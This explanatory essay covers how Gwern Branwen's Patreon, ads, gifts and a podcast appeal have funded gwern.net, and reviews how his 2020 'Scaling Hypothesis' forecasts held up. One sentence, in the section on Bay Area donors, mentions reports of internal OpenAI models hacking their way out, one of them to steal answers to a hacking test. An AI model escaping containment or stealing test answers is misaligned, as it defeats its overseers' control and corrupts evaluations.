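# Gwern's Patreon: how readers fund gwern.net and its essays on AI scaling

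## Who Gwern is and how the site was funded before Patreon

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an American freelance writer and researcher who publishes long essays on his website, gwern.net. He has never put the essays behind a paywall. Since the second half of 2015, some readers have funded his writing through Patreon, a website where supporters (patrons) make recurring payments to creators, in this case monthly. In AI, Gwern is known mainly for his 2020 essay "The Scaling Hypothesis", but patrons fund all his writing, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

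### The site and its subjects

On the front page of gwern.net, Branwen says he is best known for writing about AI scaling, neural networks that generate poetry or anime pictures, darknet markets (hidden online markets, chiefly for drugs), Bitcoin, blinded self-experiments and memory training. *About This Website* adds statistics, philosophy, programming and criticism. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Gwern*, he said his first big hit was a step-by-step account, with screenshots, of ordering from the darknet market Silk Road.

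Gwern learned to write on Wikipedia. In *About Gwern*, he counts more than 90,000 edits there and on related projects since January 2004. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that editing had taught him more than school or college did, and that he drifted away as other editors grew quicker to delete the detailed, obsessive articles he liked to contribute. He started his own site in late 2010.

In *Gwern's 2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, Branwen still prefers wikis to blogs and treats publishing as just another edit. *About This Website* uses the term "Long Content" for the resulting essays, which stay drafts for years and improve as he adds evidence. He deals with procrastination by keeping perpetual drafts and tweaking them, so that he never has to start anything. One such draft is his FAQ on dual n-back, a memory exercise that *Wired* reported in 2008 as raising IQ. He judged that any honest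 answer about whether it worked would take years to assemble, so he built up the page over years. He writes for his future self, who will have forgotten the details.

This makes the writing awkward to sell. Readers can pay for a newsletter's next issue, but they have no obvious moment to pay for a page that Gwern has been gradually improving since 2009.

Gwern's AI essays are written for readers who already know some technical terms. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output through a very large number of simple multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in these calculations are its parameters, which are set by training. The network makes a prediction, the training program measures the error, and every parameter moves slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This is repeated over a very large number of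 examples. Compute is the amount of calculation training takes, counted in arithmetic operations, so a larger network or more examples means more compute. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was a language model with 175 billion parameters. Gwern has called the step from its predecessor, GPT-2, to GPT-3 one of the biggest in the history of neural networks, and it prompted his 2020 essay.

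### Small gifts, affiliate links and ads

Most information about Gwern's early income comes from *Gwern.net Website Traffic*, a review of the site's visits, and often its finances, that he has written roughly every six months since 2011. All sums here are in nominal dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

Gwern's first rewards were small and not always cash. In the second half of 2011 Zeo, which made sleep-tracking headbands, sent him a free set worth about $50 because it liked his sleep experiments. A few people sent bitcoins, including one who sent 20, then worth a little over $100. In the first half of 2012 he listed four PayPal gifts totaling $114, including $100 from a reader who wanted him to keep better backups. In the next six months he received $270 in six PayPal gifts, $200 of it from one person, and about $21 in bitcoins.

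Readership grew from 191,015 page views in the second half of 2011 to 758,843 in the second half of 2012, but gifts brought in little. In late 2012 he received roughly a dollar for every 2,600 page views. An ebook on sleep might have paid better, but it fell through when the publisher, O'Reilly, cancelled the series.

Early in 2013 his contract work dried up, which he wrote was largely his own fault, and he looked for other income. The easiest option was to turn the site's existing Amazon links into affiliate links, which pay a commission when a reader buys something. This cost readers nothing and took only a small code change. The links earned $47 in the first quarter and $130 in the second.

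He next tried Google's AdSense, which he found more painful. AdSense places banner ads on a page and pays the owner, mostly by the click. About 60% of his visitors blocked ads, and only 0.17% of ad views led to a click. Over 80 days he made about $260, or a little under $100 a month, which he called "Helpful, but not rent-paying."

Gifts brought in more on one occasion, when Gwern's essay on which products Google tends to shut down reached the front page of Hacker News, a technology forum where users vote links up. An acquaintance mentioned there that Gwern could use some money. Fourteen people gave a total of $408 through PayPal, and four Bitcoin gifts added $189. This was more than twice what he had received in the previous half-year, but it depended on a popular essay and on someone else asking for him, and he could hardly plan on either.

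In May 2013 Nava Whiteford, who had heard that Gwern was aiming for $300 a month, offered him that amount in bitcoins for a banner linking to HTerm, Whiteford's graphical terminal program. Gwern called it a "combination purchase/donation" and accepted because it was larger and steadier than his AdSense income. Affiliate links, AdSense and gifts together had brought in $1,034 over six months, about $172 a month.

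### What a banner ad cost

AdSense later returned to the site, and by 2017 it was earning about $30 a month. Gwern ran an experiment to find out whether even that was worth having, and wrote it up as *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*. The experiment came two years after he had opened the Patreon, so it can't have been his reason for opening it, but it does bear on whether ads could ever have been a serious alternative.

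The usual way to test a web page is to show different versions to different visitors and compare how long they stay. Gwern thought this would miss the main harm, because a reader put off by an ad might not share the link, and the site would then lose visits from other people. So he randomised days, in two-day blocks, instead of visitors. A short script in each page looked up the date in a list of random ones and zeros, fixed in advance, and showed or hid the banner accordingly. He then compared total traffic with and without the banner. The data cover 288 days, from 1 January to 15 October 2017, with 380,140 page views.

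He also worked out beforehand how much traffic he was willing to lose to ads. The ads brought in $360 a year, and after some introspection he valued a page view at two cents. The $360 was therefore worth 18,000 page views, or 2.8% of the 635,123 he had in 2016. Only about 40% of his traffic saw ads, so the break-even point was a loss of roughly 7% among those readers. He expected the actual loss to be small, reasoning that ads couldn't be very bad if many people never install an ad blocker.

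His model predicted each day's traffic from the previous four days and estimated how much exposure to ads reduced it. It estimated a 14% loss if every page view carried an ad, with a 95% credible interval of 13% to 16%. During the actual test, ads ran only on some days and many visitors blocked them, and he reported an average loss of 9.7%. That was well above his threshold, so he removed the banner in September 2017.

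The size of the effect is less certain than that interval suggests. The script read the date from each visitor's computer, so readers in other time zones saw ads on days that should have had none. Gwern noticed this some months in and switched to analysing the share of page views that had carried an ad, which was a sensible fix but lost part of the benefit of randomising. In a plain comparison, the site averaged 1,328 page views on days without ads and 1,309 on days with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

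The model was also biased toward finding harm, because Gwern built it so that the effect of ads could be harmful or nil but never beneficial. As a check, he shuffled the exposure figures among the days 5,000 times, which should destroy any real effect, and the model still estimated an average harm of 3.5%. In about 1.4% of the shuffles, it estimated a harm as large as the one in the real data. So some harm is likely, but the range of 13% to 16% is much too narrow. The 9.7% figure is also a little misleading, because it averages daily percentages, which gives slow days a lot of weight. Over the whole test, the model estimated a loss of 15,458 page views, or about 4% of the total.

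Gwern said he still doubted the result, and he began a second test in September 2018. It fixed the time-zone mistake and used a single small static image, to check whether slow-loading or personalised ads had caused the earlier result. During the test, another of his projects, a site of computer-generated anime faces, went viral and distorted the data so much that after six months some estimates ranged from an 18% gain to a 14% loss. He extended the test to December 2019 but has not published a final analysis.

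Companies with far more users have produced better evidence that ads drive people away. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* collects several such studies. The most convincing is an experiment by Huang and colleagues on 34 million listeners of the music service Pandora. Over nearly two years, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by about 2%. Gwern multiplies this by Pandora's usual 3.6 ads an hour to get a total harm of 7.5%. This assumes the effect is linear down to zero ads, but the lowest ad load in the experiment was 2.7 an hour. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. When luu (2017) posted *A/B test of banner ads vs. traffic* to Hacker News, one commenter who had run hundreds of forums reported that removing banners had raised engagement on every measure. The commenter had settled on affiliate links, which had earned Gwern very little.

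Losing some readers to ads may be worthwhile for a site that depends on ad revenue, but it makes little sense for one that depends on donations, because every lost reader is a possible lost patron. Gwern's ads were also bringing in only $30 a month. Dropping them was therefore justified even if the true harm was only about half the 14% he measured, as long as he valued readers about as highly as he said he did.

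### From Gratipay to Patreon

By the end of 2013, Gwern had received one-off gifts in bursts and earned little from ads, but Whiteford's fixed monthly sum had worked. The obvious improvement was to get regular money from many people, so that losing any one of them wouldn't matter much. In the second half of 2013, Gwern tried two services for small payments, Flattr and Gratipay, and found that Gratipay did better. P2P Foundation's *Gratipay, Liberapay* (2016) describes Gratipay as an open-source tipping system, first called Gittip, for developers and creators who contribute to the commons.

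Gwern's page on Silk Road drew 396,993 of the site's 832,415 page views in the first half of 2013, nearly half, and the market went offline that October. In the first half of 2014, the site's daily traffic fell to about half of what it had been in the previous six months. Any income that depended on page views would presumably have fallen too. Yet in his review of that period, Gwern wrote that Gratipay had "worked out much better than I expected", and at the end of 2014 he reported that it was still working well. He gave no sums, so we can't tell how much better. But most of the people who tipped him seem not to have come to the site to read about buying drugs.

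Boddie, who writes a blog about free software, recalls that Gratipay suspended its operations because finance-industry regulations might apply to it, an episode that became known as the "Gratipocalypse". In his review of the first half of 2015, Gwern wrote that regulation had forced Gratipay to change, that it was no longer useful for donations, and that he would probably switch to Patreon.

He opened the Patreon in the second half of that year. By the start of January 2016 it brought in about $300 a month, the amount he had been aiming for when Whiteford wrote to him in 2013.

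## What the Patreon earns and what independence it buys

Gwern's Patreon peaked at $1,455 a month in early 2021 and had fallen to $1,000 or less by August 2024. The figures below come from his half-yearly reviews in *Gwern.net Website Traffic*, except the 2024 figure, which he gave in his interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast.

### Monthly income since 2015

Monthly Patreon income, in nominal dollars:

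| Year | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | not yet open | about 300 |
| 2016 | no figure | 310 |
| 2017 | 600 | 700 |
| 2018 | 670 | 835 |
| 2019 | 838 | 884 |
| 2020 | 1,123 | 1,336 |
| 2021 | 1,455 | 1,333 |
| 2022 | about 1,300 | no figure |
| 2023 | no figure | no figure |
| 2024 | no figure | 900 to 1,000 (August) |

Gwern has not reported a monthly sum since August 2024, and he doesn't give the number of patrons in any of the reviews. The Patreon is still running, and *July 2026 News* (Branwen, 2026) credits his Patreon donors with making the newsletter possible.

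He explains some of the jumps in income. It almost doubled in early 2017 after he rewrote his Patreon profile, added "social proof" (presumably endorsements) and tweeted about it. He doesn't report trying this again. He suspected that his deep-learning projects were largely responsible for the next big rise, in 2020. That year he was training GPT-2 to compose music and publishing samples of GPT-3's fiction.

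Traffic alone doesn't seem to bring in patrons. Gwern's anime-face site drew over a million visits in February 2019, yet the Patreon grew by only $3 a month over that half-year. The Patreon peaked in early 2021, while page views were falling steeply. The patrons are presumably a small group who follow his work closely.

The Patreon brought in roughly $10,000 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2022. The total is about $70,100 if each monthly level Gwern reported lasted six months. This leaves out the first half of 2016, which would add about $1,800 at $300 a month. The estimate is probably a little high because Gwern reported the level at the end of each period, and it was usually rising.

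Gwern's earnings are unusually high for Patreon. Frank Hecker analyzed about 130,000 projects that reported monthly earnings in December 2022. The median project earned $25 a month, and fewer than 3% earned over $1,000. Hecker found that earnings were roughly log-normal, meaning that their natural logarithms form a bell curve, with a mean of 3.33 and a standard deviation of 1.84. Gwern's most recent figure at the time was about $1,300, whose logarithm of 7.17 is 2.09 standard deviations above the mean. Under that distribution, about 1.8% of projects, or some 2,400, would have earned more.

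But earnings rise steeply among those 2,400. The median was almost $25,000 a month for the top 100 projects and about $4,200 for the next 1,000. Gwern ranked near the top of Patreon but earned far less than the people who make a comfortable living from it. His true rank was probably somewhat lower, because about 80,000 projects, including many of the most popular, hid their earnings.

Hecker's data also allow a guess at how many patrons Gwern has. The average project received $6.83 a month per patron, and Hecker found that this amount hardly depended on the number of patrons. At that rate, $900 to $1,000 a month would mean about 140 patrons. The amount per patron varies so much between projects that 80 or 250 patrons wouldn't be surprising.

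### The Dwarkesh Patel interview

One podcast episode brought Gwern more money than seven years of Patreon income. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in August 2024 and released the episode that November, with a friend of Patel's voicing Gwern's words. Near the end, Patel asked what it would take for Gwern to move to San Francisco. Gwern answered that if someone gave him $50,000 to $100,000 a year to keep writing full-time there, he would take it "in a heartbeat". Patel then sent listeners to a donation page that took payments through the online payment service Stripe.

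In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen writes that the appeal did far better than he had expected, bringing in a six-figure sum in donations and many offers of short-term housing. He wrote this in 2026, so the money arrived within about two years. He doesn't give the exact amount or say how many people donated or who they were.

An acquaintance's remark on Hacker News had done the same on a smaller scale in 2013. The Patreon's low income may therefore reflect how rarely anyone asked readers for money, at least as much as how little they valued the writing. Patel told Gwern in the interview that he never advertised the Patreon. Gwern agreed that he should probably advertise it more, but said he was too proud.

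### No paywall and few rewards

Patrons get very little that other readers don't. Even the newsletter is free, and Gwern told Patel that it was awkward to think of good rewards that don't need a paywall. He said Scott Alexander and others do well on Patreon and Substack because they like writing regular updates, and he doesn't. He said of his own Patreon, "I just let it run and hope it works."

This probably costs him money. Andy Matuschak is an independent researcher who invents tools for thinking and learning, and his main income is a Patreon program with hundreds of members. His research is free to read, but members also get essays about work in progress, online events and early prototypes. Matuschak (2023) recalls in *Three years of crowdfunded research* that visitors were several times less likely to sign up and stay when he framed the program as more of a plain donation in early 2020.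 Perks seem to matter even to people who think of themselves as donors, since his members overwhelmingly said in surveys that they had joined to support the research, and only a small fraction gave the exclusive material as a main reason.

Gwern makes up the shortfall from savings. He told Patel that some early bitcoins had made him enough money to write "for a long time, but not forever". Some of these may have been the early gifts from readers, but he hasn't said which coins he kept or how much they were worth, so we can't tell whether patrons or Bitcoin have paid for more of the writing.

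He also spends very little. Patel titled the episode "Anonymous writer who predicted AI trajectory on $12K/year salary", and said in the interview that Gwern must be living on less than $12,000 a year. But Patel got this number by multiplying the monthly Patreon income by twelve, just after Gwern had said that he covered "the rest" from savings. If he was drawing on savings, he was spending more than the Patreon paid him, but he didn't correct the figure, so it is probably not far off.

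Either way, he lived frugally. In 2018 the mailing service MailChimp began charging him $30 a month because his newsletter had passed 2,000 subscribers. The fee was under 5% of his Patreon income, but he found it hard to justify for a newsletter that earned nothing directly, and he switched to a free service.

### Freedom to be unpopular

The subjects Gwern chooses are a good argument for this kind of funding. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he could have become an AI researcher or a manager at one of the big AI companies, but he dropped out of computer science, which he blamed on an excruciatingly boring Java curriculum. After that, he said, writing about darknet markets and behavioral genetics made it hard to move into anything else, because such topics "don't exactly scream 'great hire,'" but patrons still paid him.

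Gwern didn't have to answer to an employer, but by his own account few employers would have wanted to hire him, so "independence" slightly overstates his position.

He has used the freedom. In early 2017, during the half-year when the Patreon almost doubled, he spent much of his time adjusting the website and writing statistical pieces he expected would never be popular, including exact solutions to a coin-flipping game. In *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, Branwen says he writes for himself "from start to finish" and gives his perfume reviews as an example. "The Scaling Hypothesis" was an exception, written to wake up people who worried about AI safety.

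He can also take as long as he needs on an essay. "Evolution as Backstop for RL", which is about how crude, slow ways of learning correct cleverer ones, began as an argument about why corporations don't evolve. Gwern added material on neural networks as he read more of DeepMind's research, and later an explanation of why pain is so hard to ignore. If a funder had required a final report after a year, the essay would probably have covered only corporations.

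Site design is a harder case, because Gwern admits that his readers might be better off if he did something else. Patel raised the common complaint that the time Gwern spends on the site's appearance would be worth millions of dollars to society if he spent it writing. Gwern said he had "no defense at all" on those terms. He does it because he likes it, though he added that checking the formatting makes him reread old essays and notice things to fix.

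In the second half of 2021, Branwen spent much of his time on a tagging system and on links between related pages. He admitted that he hadn't done much writing, and sent out no newsletter after June. The site work continued into 2022, and *Changelog* lists more than 220 new link icons for that February alone. Between mid-2021 and mid-2022, the Patreon fell from $1,455 to about $1,300 a month, or 11%. Patrons mostly kept paying, though many employers would have objected well before then.

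Matuschak has had a similar experience. About 2% of his members leave each month, and the rate has hardly changed with new perks, more frequent publication or faster progress. This protects a writer from the audience's moods, but working harder won't stop members from leaving, so income shrinks unless new ones join. If Gwern's patrons had left at 2% a month and nobody had replaced them, $1,300 in mid-2022 would have fallen to about $770 by August 2024. The actual figure was $900 to $1,000, so either his patrons left more slowly than Matuschak's or he was still attracting some new ones.

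Matuschak values not having to please a grant or tenure committee, but he doesn't feel entirely free of his members. He wonders how fast he must make visible progress and how far his interests may stray. He also worries that people who pay for other writers' exclusive posts will expect the same from him. He has decided he must not act on these worries, even if he could find out what members want, because that would make for terrible research. Gwern has the advantage of having promised his patrons much less, since he offers so few rewards.

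### What the freedom cost

In 2024 Gwern was living, in his words, "in the middle of nowhere". He had no health insurance, seldom traveled or ate out, and used a free gym. When his bedroom floor began to collapse, he propped it up with scrap wood and a joist. He told Patel that he didn't mind much, since he spent all his time reading, but that his luck in avoiding a real emergency couldn't last forever. A large bill could have forced him to draw more on his savings or find paid work.

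He told Patel that mostly money kept him from moving to San Francisco, and that he hated to think how many months of writing he would give up for each month there. He wanted $50,000 to $100,000, and even the low end was more than four times what the Patreon paid in a year. He envied people who could travel and socialize, and those with power and inside positions at companies such as Anthropic. He said that a writer working alone can go badly wrong without anyone noticing, and has no colleagues to convince.

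It's also unclear how much of the independence came from the Patreon. Gwern had already been writing about whatever he liked for about five years when he opened it, and his savings would have let him continue for some time. The Patreon made them last longer and may have spared him client work. Gwern names twelve organizations and people he has worked for, published in or consulted for, including *Wired*, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. Only two, the FBI in 2016 and GiveWell in 2017, date from after 2015. This is consistent with him no longer needing clients, although he also lists unnamed private clients from 2009 onward.

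The arrangement also depends on Patreon itself. Gwern had already lost one source of regular income when Gratipay changed. Matuschak advises newcomers against Patreon because creators who switch services must ask every member to re-enter their payment details. Gwern's Stripe page gives him a second way to receive money from readers.

### Whether others could copy it

Patel told Gwern that with adequate funding, other people who wanted to be independent researchers would see that it was a viable career, and "more Gwerns would exist". Gwern said he didn't necessarily want more Gwerns and would be happy if people wrote better Reddit comments or hosted PDFs so that links kept working. He also warned aspiring writers that his life was "not an example they can imitate", because it rested on luck with Bitcoin, good health and a willingness to live like a monk.

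The evidence mostly supports Gwern. In a blog post, Kevin Kelly proposed the popular theory that a creator needs only 1,000 "true fans" who each provide $100 a year in profit. Hecker found 31 Patreon projects with at least 1,000 patrons paying an average of $100 or more a year, before costs. Matuschak earns much more than Gwern, somewhere between a graduate student's income and a junior professor's, but he too had a financial cushion. He had saved for a decade while working in technology, owned his home and had a wife with a stable career. His revenue had leveled off by the end of 2022.

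Patel's appeal is the best counterevidence, since it showed that people would pay far more for this kind of work once someone asked them on a popular podcast. But Gwern had been publishing for 14 years by then, and his best-known predictions about AI had already attracted attention. The episode suggests that donors will support an established independent writer, though it is weak evidence about who would pay for the first ten years, when Gwern needed the bitcoins.

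### Larger gifts and the Bay Area

The donations and offers of housing led Gwern to speed up his move, and from May 2025 he spent much more time in the Bay Area. That November he was a writing coach at Inkhaven, a month-long residency in Berkeley where bloggers had to write 500 words a day or leave. He let the organizers advertise his name, which helped get the residency started, and he held office hours for an hour or two about every other day. He has not said whether they paid him. He mentions no grant or salaried job in his accounts of this period, so the donations are the only large new income he has disclosed.

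Inkhaven took more of his writing time than he had expected, and he planned a smaller role in the second one, in April 2026. He says that he did most of his writing between 2010 and 2020, when he read for around eight to ten hours a day and had little else he needed or wanted to do. By late 2025 he was also spending time on programming, travel and meeting people, and was trying to avoid what he called "public intellectual syndrome".

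Branwen's short posts became less frequent. In *Blog Posts*, he lists 25 for 2024, 19 from January to early July 2025, then none until January 2026, and six in the first half of 2026. These posts are only part of his output, and he was also writing poems, so the drop is not good evidence that the gifts made him less productive. If anything has reduced his freedom so far, it is more likely the demands on his time than donors' wishes.

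The larger risk is that he gets used to a more expensive life. If he spent $12,000 a year, $100,000 would last more than eight years, but at the rate he named for San Francisco it would last one or two. The Patreon, which once paid for most of his living costs, would cover less than a quarter of them. Free housing lowers his costs but makes him dependent on his hosts. If he needed another large gift every couple of years, he would have more reason to keep rich donors happy than if he needed $7 a month from each of 140 people.

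Many of the Bay Area's rich donors work in AI, and Gwern writes about their companies. Some of them may well have given to him, but he hasn't named his donors, so readers can't check. So far there is little sign that he has become more careful. The AI links in his July 2026 newsletter begin with two reports of internal OpenAI models hacking their way out, one of them to steal the answers to a hacking test. His subjects haven't narrowed, and his posts since May 2025 include pieces on perfume, pinball and cannibalism. This is weak evidence, because a writer under pressure would be more likely to quietly drop a critical essay than to stop linking to the news.

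## The scaling hypothesis essay and how its forecasts held up

"The Scaling Hypothesis", first published in May 2020, argues that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when trained at large enough scale on varied enough data. Models have since improved much as Gwern expected, but he misjudged how companies would react, and better algorithms have contributed more than he allowed for.

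### From GPT-3 to the scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admits he had suspected that the benefits of size would be running out by about 100 billion parameters. But GPT-3's prediction error kept falling along the same curve as that of smaller models. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law, a measured pattern in which a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and parameters grow.

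GPT-3 also showed meta-learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI had not built this ability in and had only trained a larger language model, using a design that Gwern considered obsolete. He reasoned that if size alone had produced this ability, more size should produce others.

Gwern suggested that large networks generalize because memorizing eventually takes more space than learning a rule. A network trained on text containing sums, for example, can store each answer separately or learn how to add. Gwern guessed that tens of thousands of stored answers would fit in the space an addition rule takes up, so at first memorizing is the easier way to predict the text. But internet text contains far more sums than that, and each new one needs another stored answer, while the rule stays the same size. With enough examples, the rule takes up less space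 than the stored answers, and training favors it. Meta-learning would arise in the same way, because varied text contains so many slightly different tasks that a general method for working out the task takes less space than learning each one separately. Gwern acknowledged that researchers were still debating why large networks generalize.

He also explained why better prediction should require intelligence, using error measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Knowing how common each letter is lowers it to about 5, and knowing whole words lowers it to 3 or 4. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, and people reach about 0.7. The remaining improvements are tiny but difficult. A model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" improves by less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses between "he" and "she". So a small drop in error late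 in training can reflect a large gain in understanding.

Gwern had known for years the argument that a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, and thought it felt "too much like a magic trick". The argument did not show that anyone could afford to train such a predictor. GPT-3 convinced him that useful progress was affordable.

### What more compute buys

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues had measured the relevant curves in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that error was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Gwern used a version fitted to GPT-3:

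L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here L is the model's average error and C is its training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, for which the formula gives an error of 1.73. With 100 times the compute, the error falls by about a fifth, since 100^(−0.048) is about 0.80. With 1,000 times the compute, it falls by 28%, to 1.24. The returns diminish steadily, and whether more compute is worth the money depends on what abilities come with each drop in error.

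Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's error, from 3.3 to 1.73. He seems to have mixed up his units, because the first number is in bits and the second is in nats, which use natural logarithms. GPT-2's error would be 2.3 nats, so GPT-3 cut it by about a quarter. By his own formula, halving the error would take almost two million times the compute. The mistake made his case look weaker than it was, because another 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute would cut the error by about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had, and that step had brought meta-learning.

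Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in compute to train a larger model. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that parameters and training text should instead grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. By this rule, OpenAI should have used the same compute to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on more than three times as much text.

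*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this as the one big exception to the rule that researchers had set up their Transformers, the type of network used in GPT-3, about as well as they could. Error still fell predictably with compute, so Chinchilla didn't refute the scaling hypothesis. But it made parameter counts a poor measure of progress, and much of the 2020 discussion, including Gwern's, had relied on them.

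### The 2020 forecasts

Gwern expected models 100 to 1,000 times the scale of GPT-3 but didn't say when. Measured in compute, this forecast has held up well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used under 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, a ceiling about 320 times GPT-3's compute.

Some Claude models may fall short of 100 times, because Anthropic said many used considerably less than the ceiling. Others may exceed 320 times. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov said that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more. Rivals may also use more compute for similar results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals do.

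Parameter counts have probably grown less than a hundredfold. A model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would have 17.5 trillion parameters. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, has about 10 trillion, of which it uses perhaps 800 billion at a time.

Gwern was wrong about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race. He thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their research philosophies in response, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He thought Google Brain was too focused on short-term products, while DeepMind wanted to build intelligence piece by piece. Both had the money and hardware to copy OpenAI, but he thought they lacked conviction.

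This looked right for a few months. In late October 2020 he noted that nobody else had announced a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every input) with more than 17 billion parameters. But by May 2022, DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritizing scaling and Facebook was releasing its own version of GPT-3. Gwern also asked in the essay whether GPT-3 would start an arms race toward far larger systems trained on text, video and thousands of tasks. In October 2025 he added a note answering, "Roughly, yes."

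### The 2022 follow-up

In May 2022 Gwern wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a quick list of expectations for the next two years. He later added notes on how some of them had turned out, but he didn't grade his forecasts on video, dense parameter counts, self-driving cars or mathematics.

Gwern calls one forecast his "most important wrong prediction". He had expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly. He thought they would hide the models inside products such as search, while startups built the striking applications. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the large companies rushed to follow. Gwern says he doesn't feel bad about this mistake, because nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular a somewhat better model with a convenient web page would be. That is a fair defense of his timing, but he had already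 predicted that startups would build the striking applications, and he could have asked what Google would do if one of them succeeded.

His forecast about video held up better. He called video the next medium that would "fall" to AI, but warned that the remaining engineering could take a long time. OpenAI showed convincing clips from its Sora model in February 2024, within the two years, but didn't release it to the public until that December. Video generators have since become ordinary consumer products.

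Chinchilla led Gwern to predict that parameter growth would halt and that PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of April 2022, would remain the largest dense model. He may still be right about dense models. No company had announced a larger one by mid-2024, though several had stopped publishing their parameter counts. But parameter growth as a whole didn't stop. Companies switched to "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each input, and total counts have since gone far past PaLM's. Gwern had said that mixtures of experts might finally become useful, but he doubted the version then popular, and he now thinks the modern ones have little in common with it.

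Gwern was too pessimistic about self-driving cars. He predicted they would make no major progress, even if robotics did well, because cars couldn't run the largest models and needed extreme reliability. His forecast gained some support in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian and the company stopped its driverless service. But by May 2024 Waymo was charging for driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco, and it has since expanded to several more cities.

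Gwern called China "overrated probably" and the United States "still underrated". This was reasonable in mid-2024, when American companies had the best models, but his view of China has held up poorly. DeepSeek came close to the American leaders in early 2025, and Chinese companies have released many of the strongest models that anyone can download. Gwern had been especially doubtful about Chinese work on mixtures of experts, and later noted that much of it had been worthless. But DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2, another strong Chinese model, are mixtures of experts.

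Gwern mentioned mathematics only as a possible surprise ("Perhaps math?"). He suggested that automated theorem proving might soon improve suddenly, because language models were getting better at coding and at reasoning step by step. In July 2024, two months after his forecast period ended, DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. By 2026 an OpenAI model was producing groundbreaking results in research mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Gwern was right about the direction but slightly early.

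The other forecasts on the list have had mixed results. He judges his forecast that neural networks would take over the analysis of tables of data "largely true". He also expected the largest vision models to become robust against images altered to fool them, and now marks that forecast "not yet proven". He can't grade his hopes for a successor to Gato, DeepMind's model for many kinds of task, because Google dropped that research after ChatGPT to concentrate on language models.

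### The case that larger models would disappoint

The blogger nostalgebraist agreed with much of Gwern's argument but expected much less from scaling. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) accepted that error would keep falling with compute and that a model which truly understood all the patterns in its text would have a large fraction of human abilities, but questioned how quickly models would get there. If the important abilities came only with the last small reductions in error, reaching them might take so much compute that the scaling laws would have no practical importance.

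GPT-3 was supposed to show that the abilities came sooner, but nost found the evidence weak. On most tests, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. GPT-3 was given only examples in a prompt, which nost considered a very unreliable way to measure ability because a larger model might score higher simply by being better at inferring the task from the prompt.

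This objection applied to meta-learning too. The writer janus had found that once a prompt described the task clearly enough, adding examples didn't help. The examples might therefore have indicated which familiar task GPT-3 should do, without teaching it a new one, a question OpenAI's paper had left open.

Nost predicted that larger models would be very useful but "banal". They wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and they would remain weak at abstract reasoning. Nost drafted the post in July 2021 and no longer fully endorsed it when publishing it that November.

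The prediction about abilities failed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. These tasks have checkable answers, so nost's complaint about prompts doesn't account for the result.

It is harder to tell whether lower error made the models smarter. In November 2026 OpenAI published the error of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, measured after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to overfeed.news, the error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it then changed little until after GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models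 improved greatly in those years, but mostly through later training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* similarly finds that capability scores began rising 90% faster around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Although the forecast of banal models doesn't hold up, nost's doubts about falling error hold up fairly well for those three years.

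Then pretraining started to improve again. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in 2022–2025. OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs began with a model whose error was about 0.76, 23% below GPT-3.5's. In 2020, Gwern asked what a further improvement of about 30% over GPT-3 would bring and answered, "I don't know." The two percentages come from different kinds of text, so the comparison is rough. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the sudden change is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

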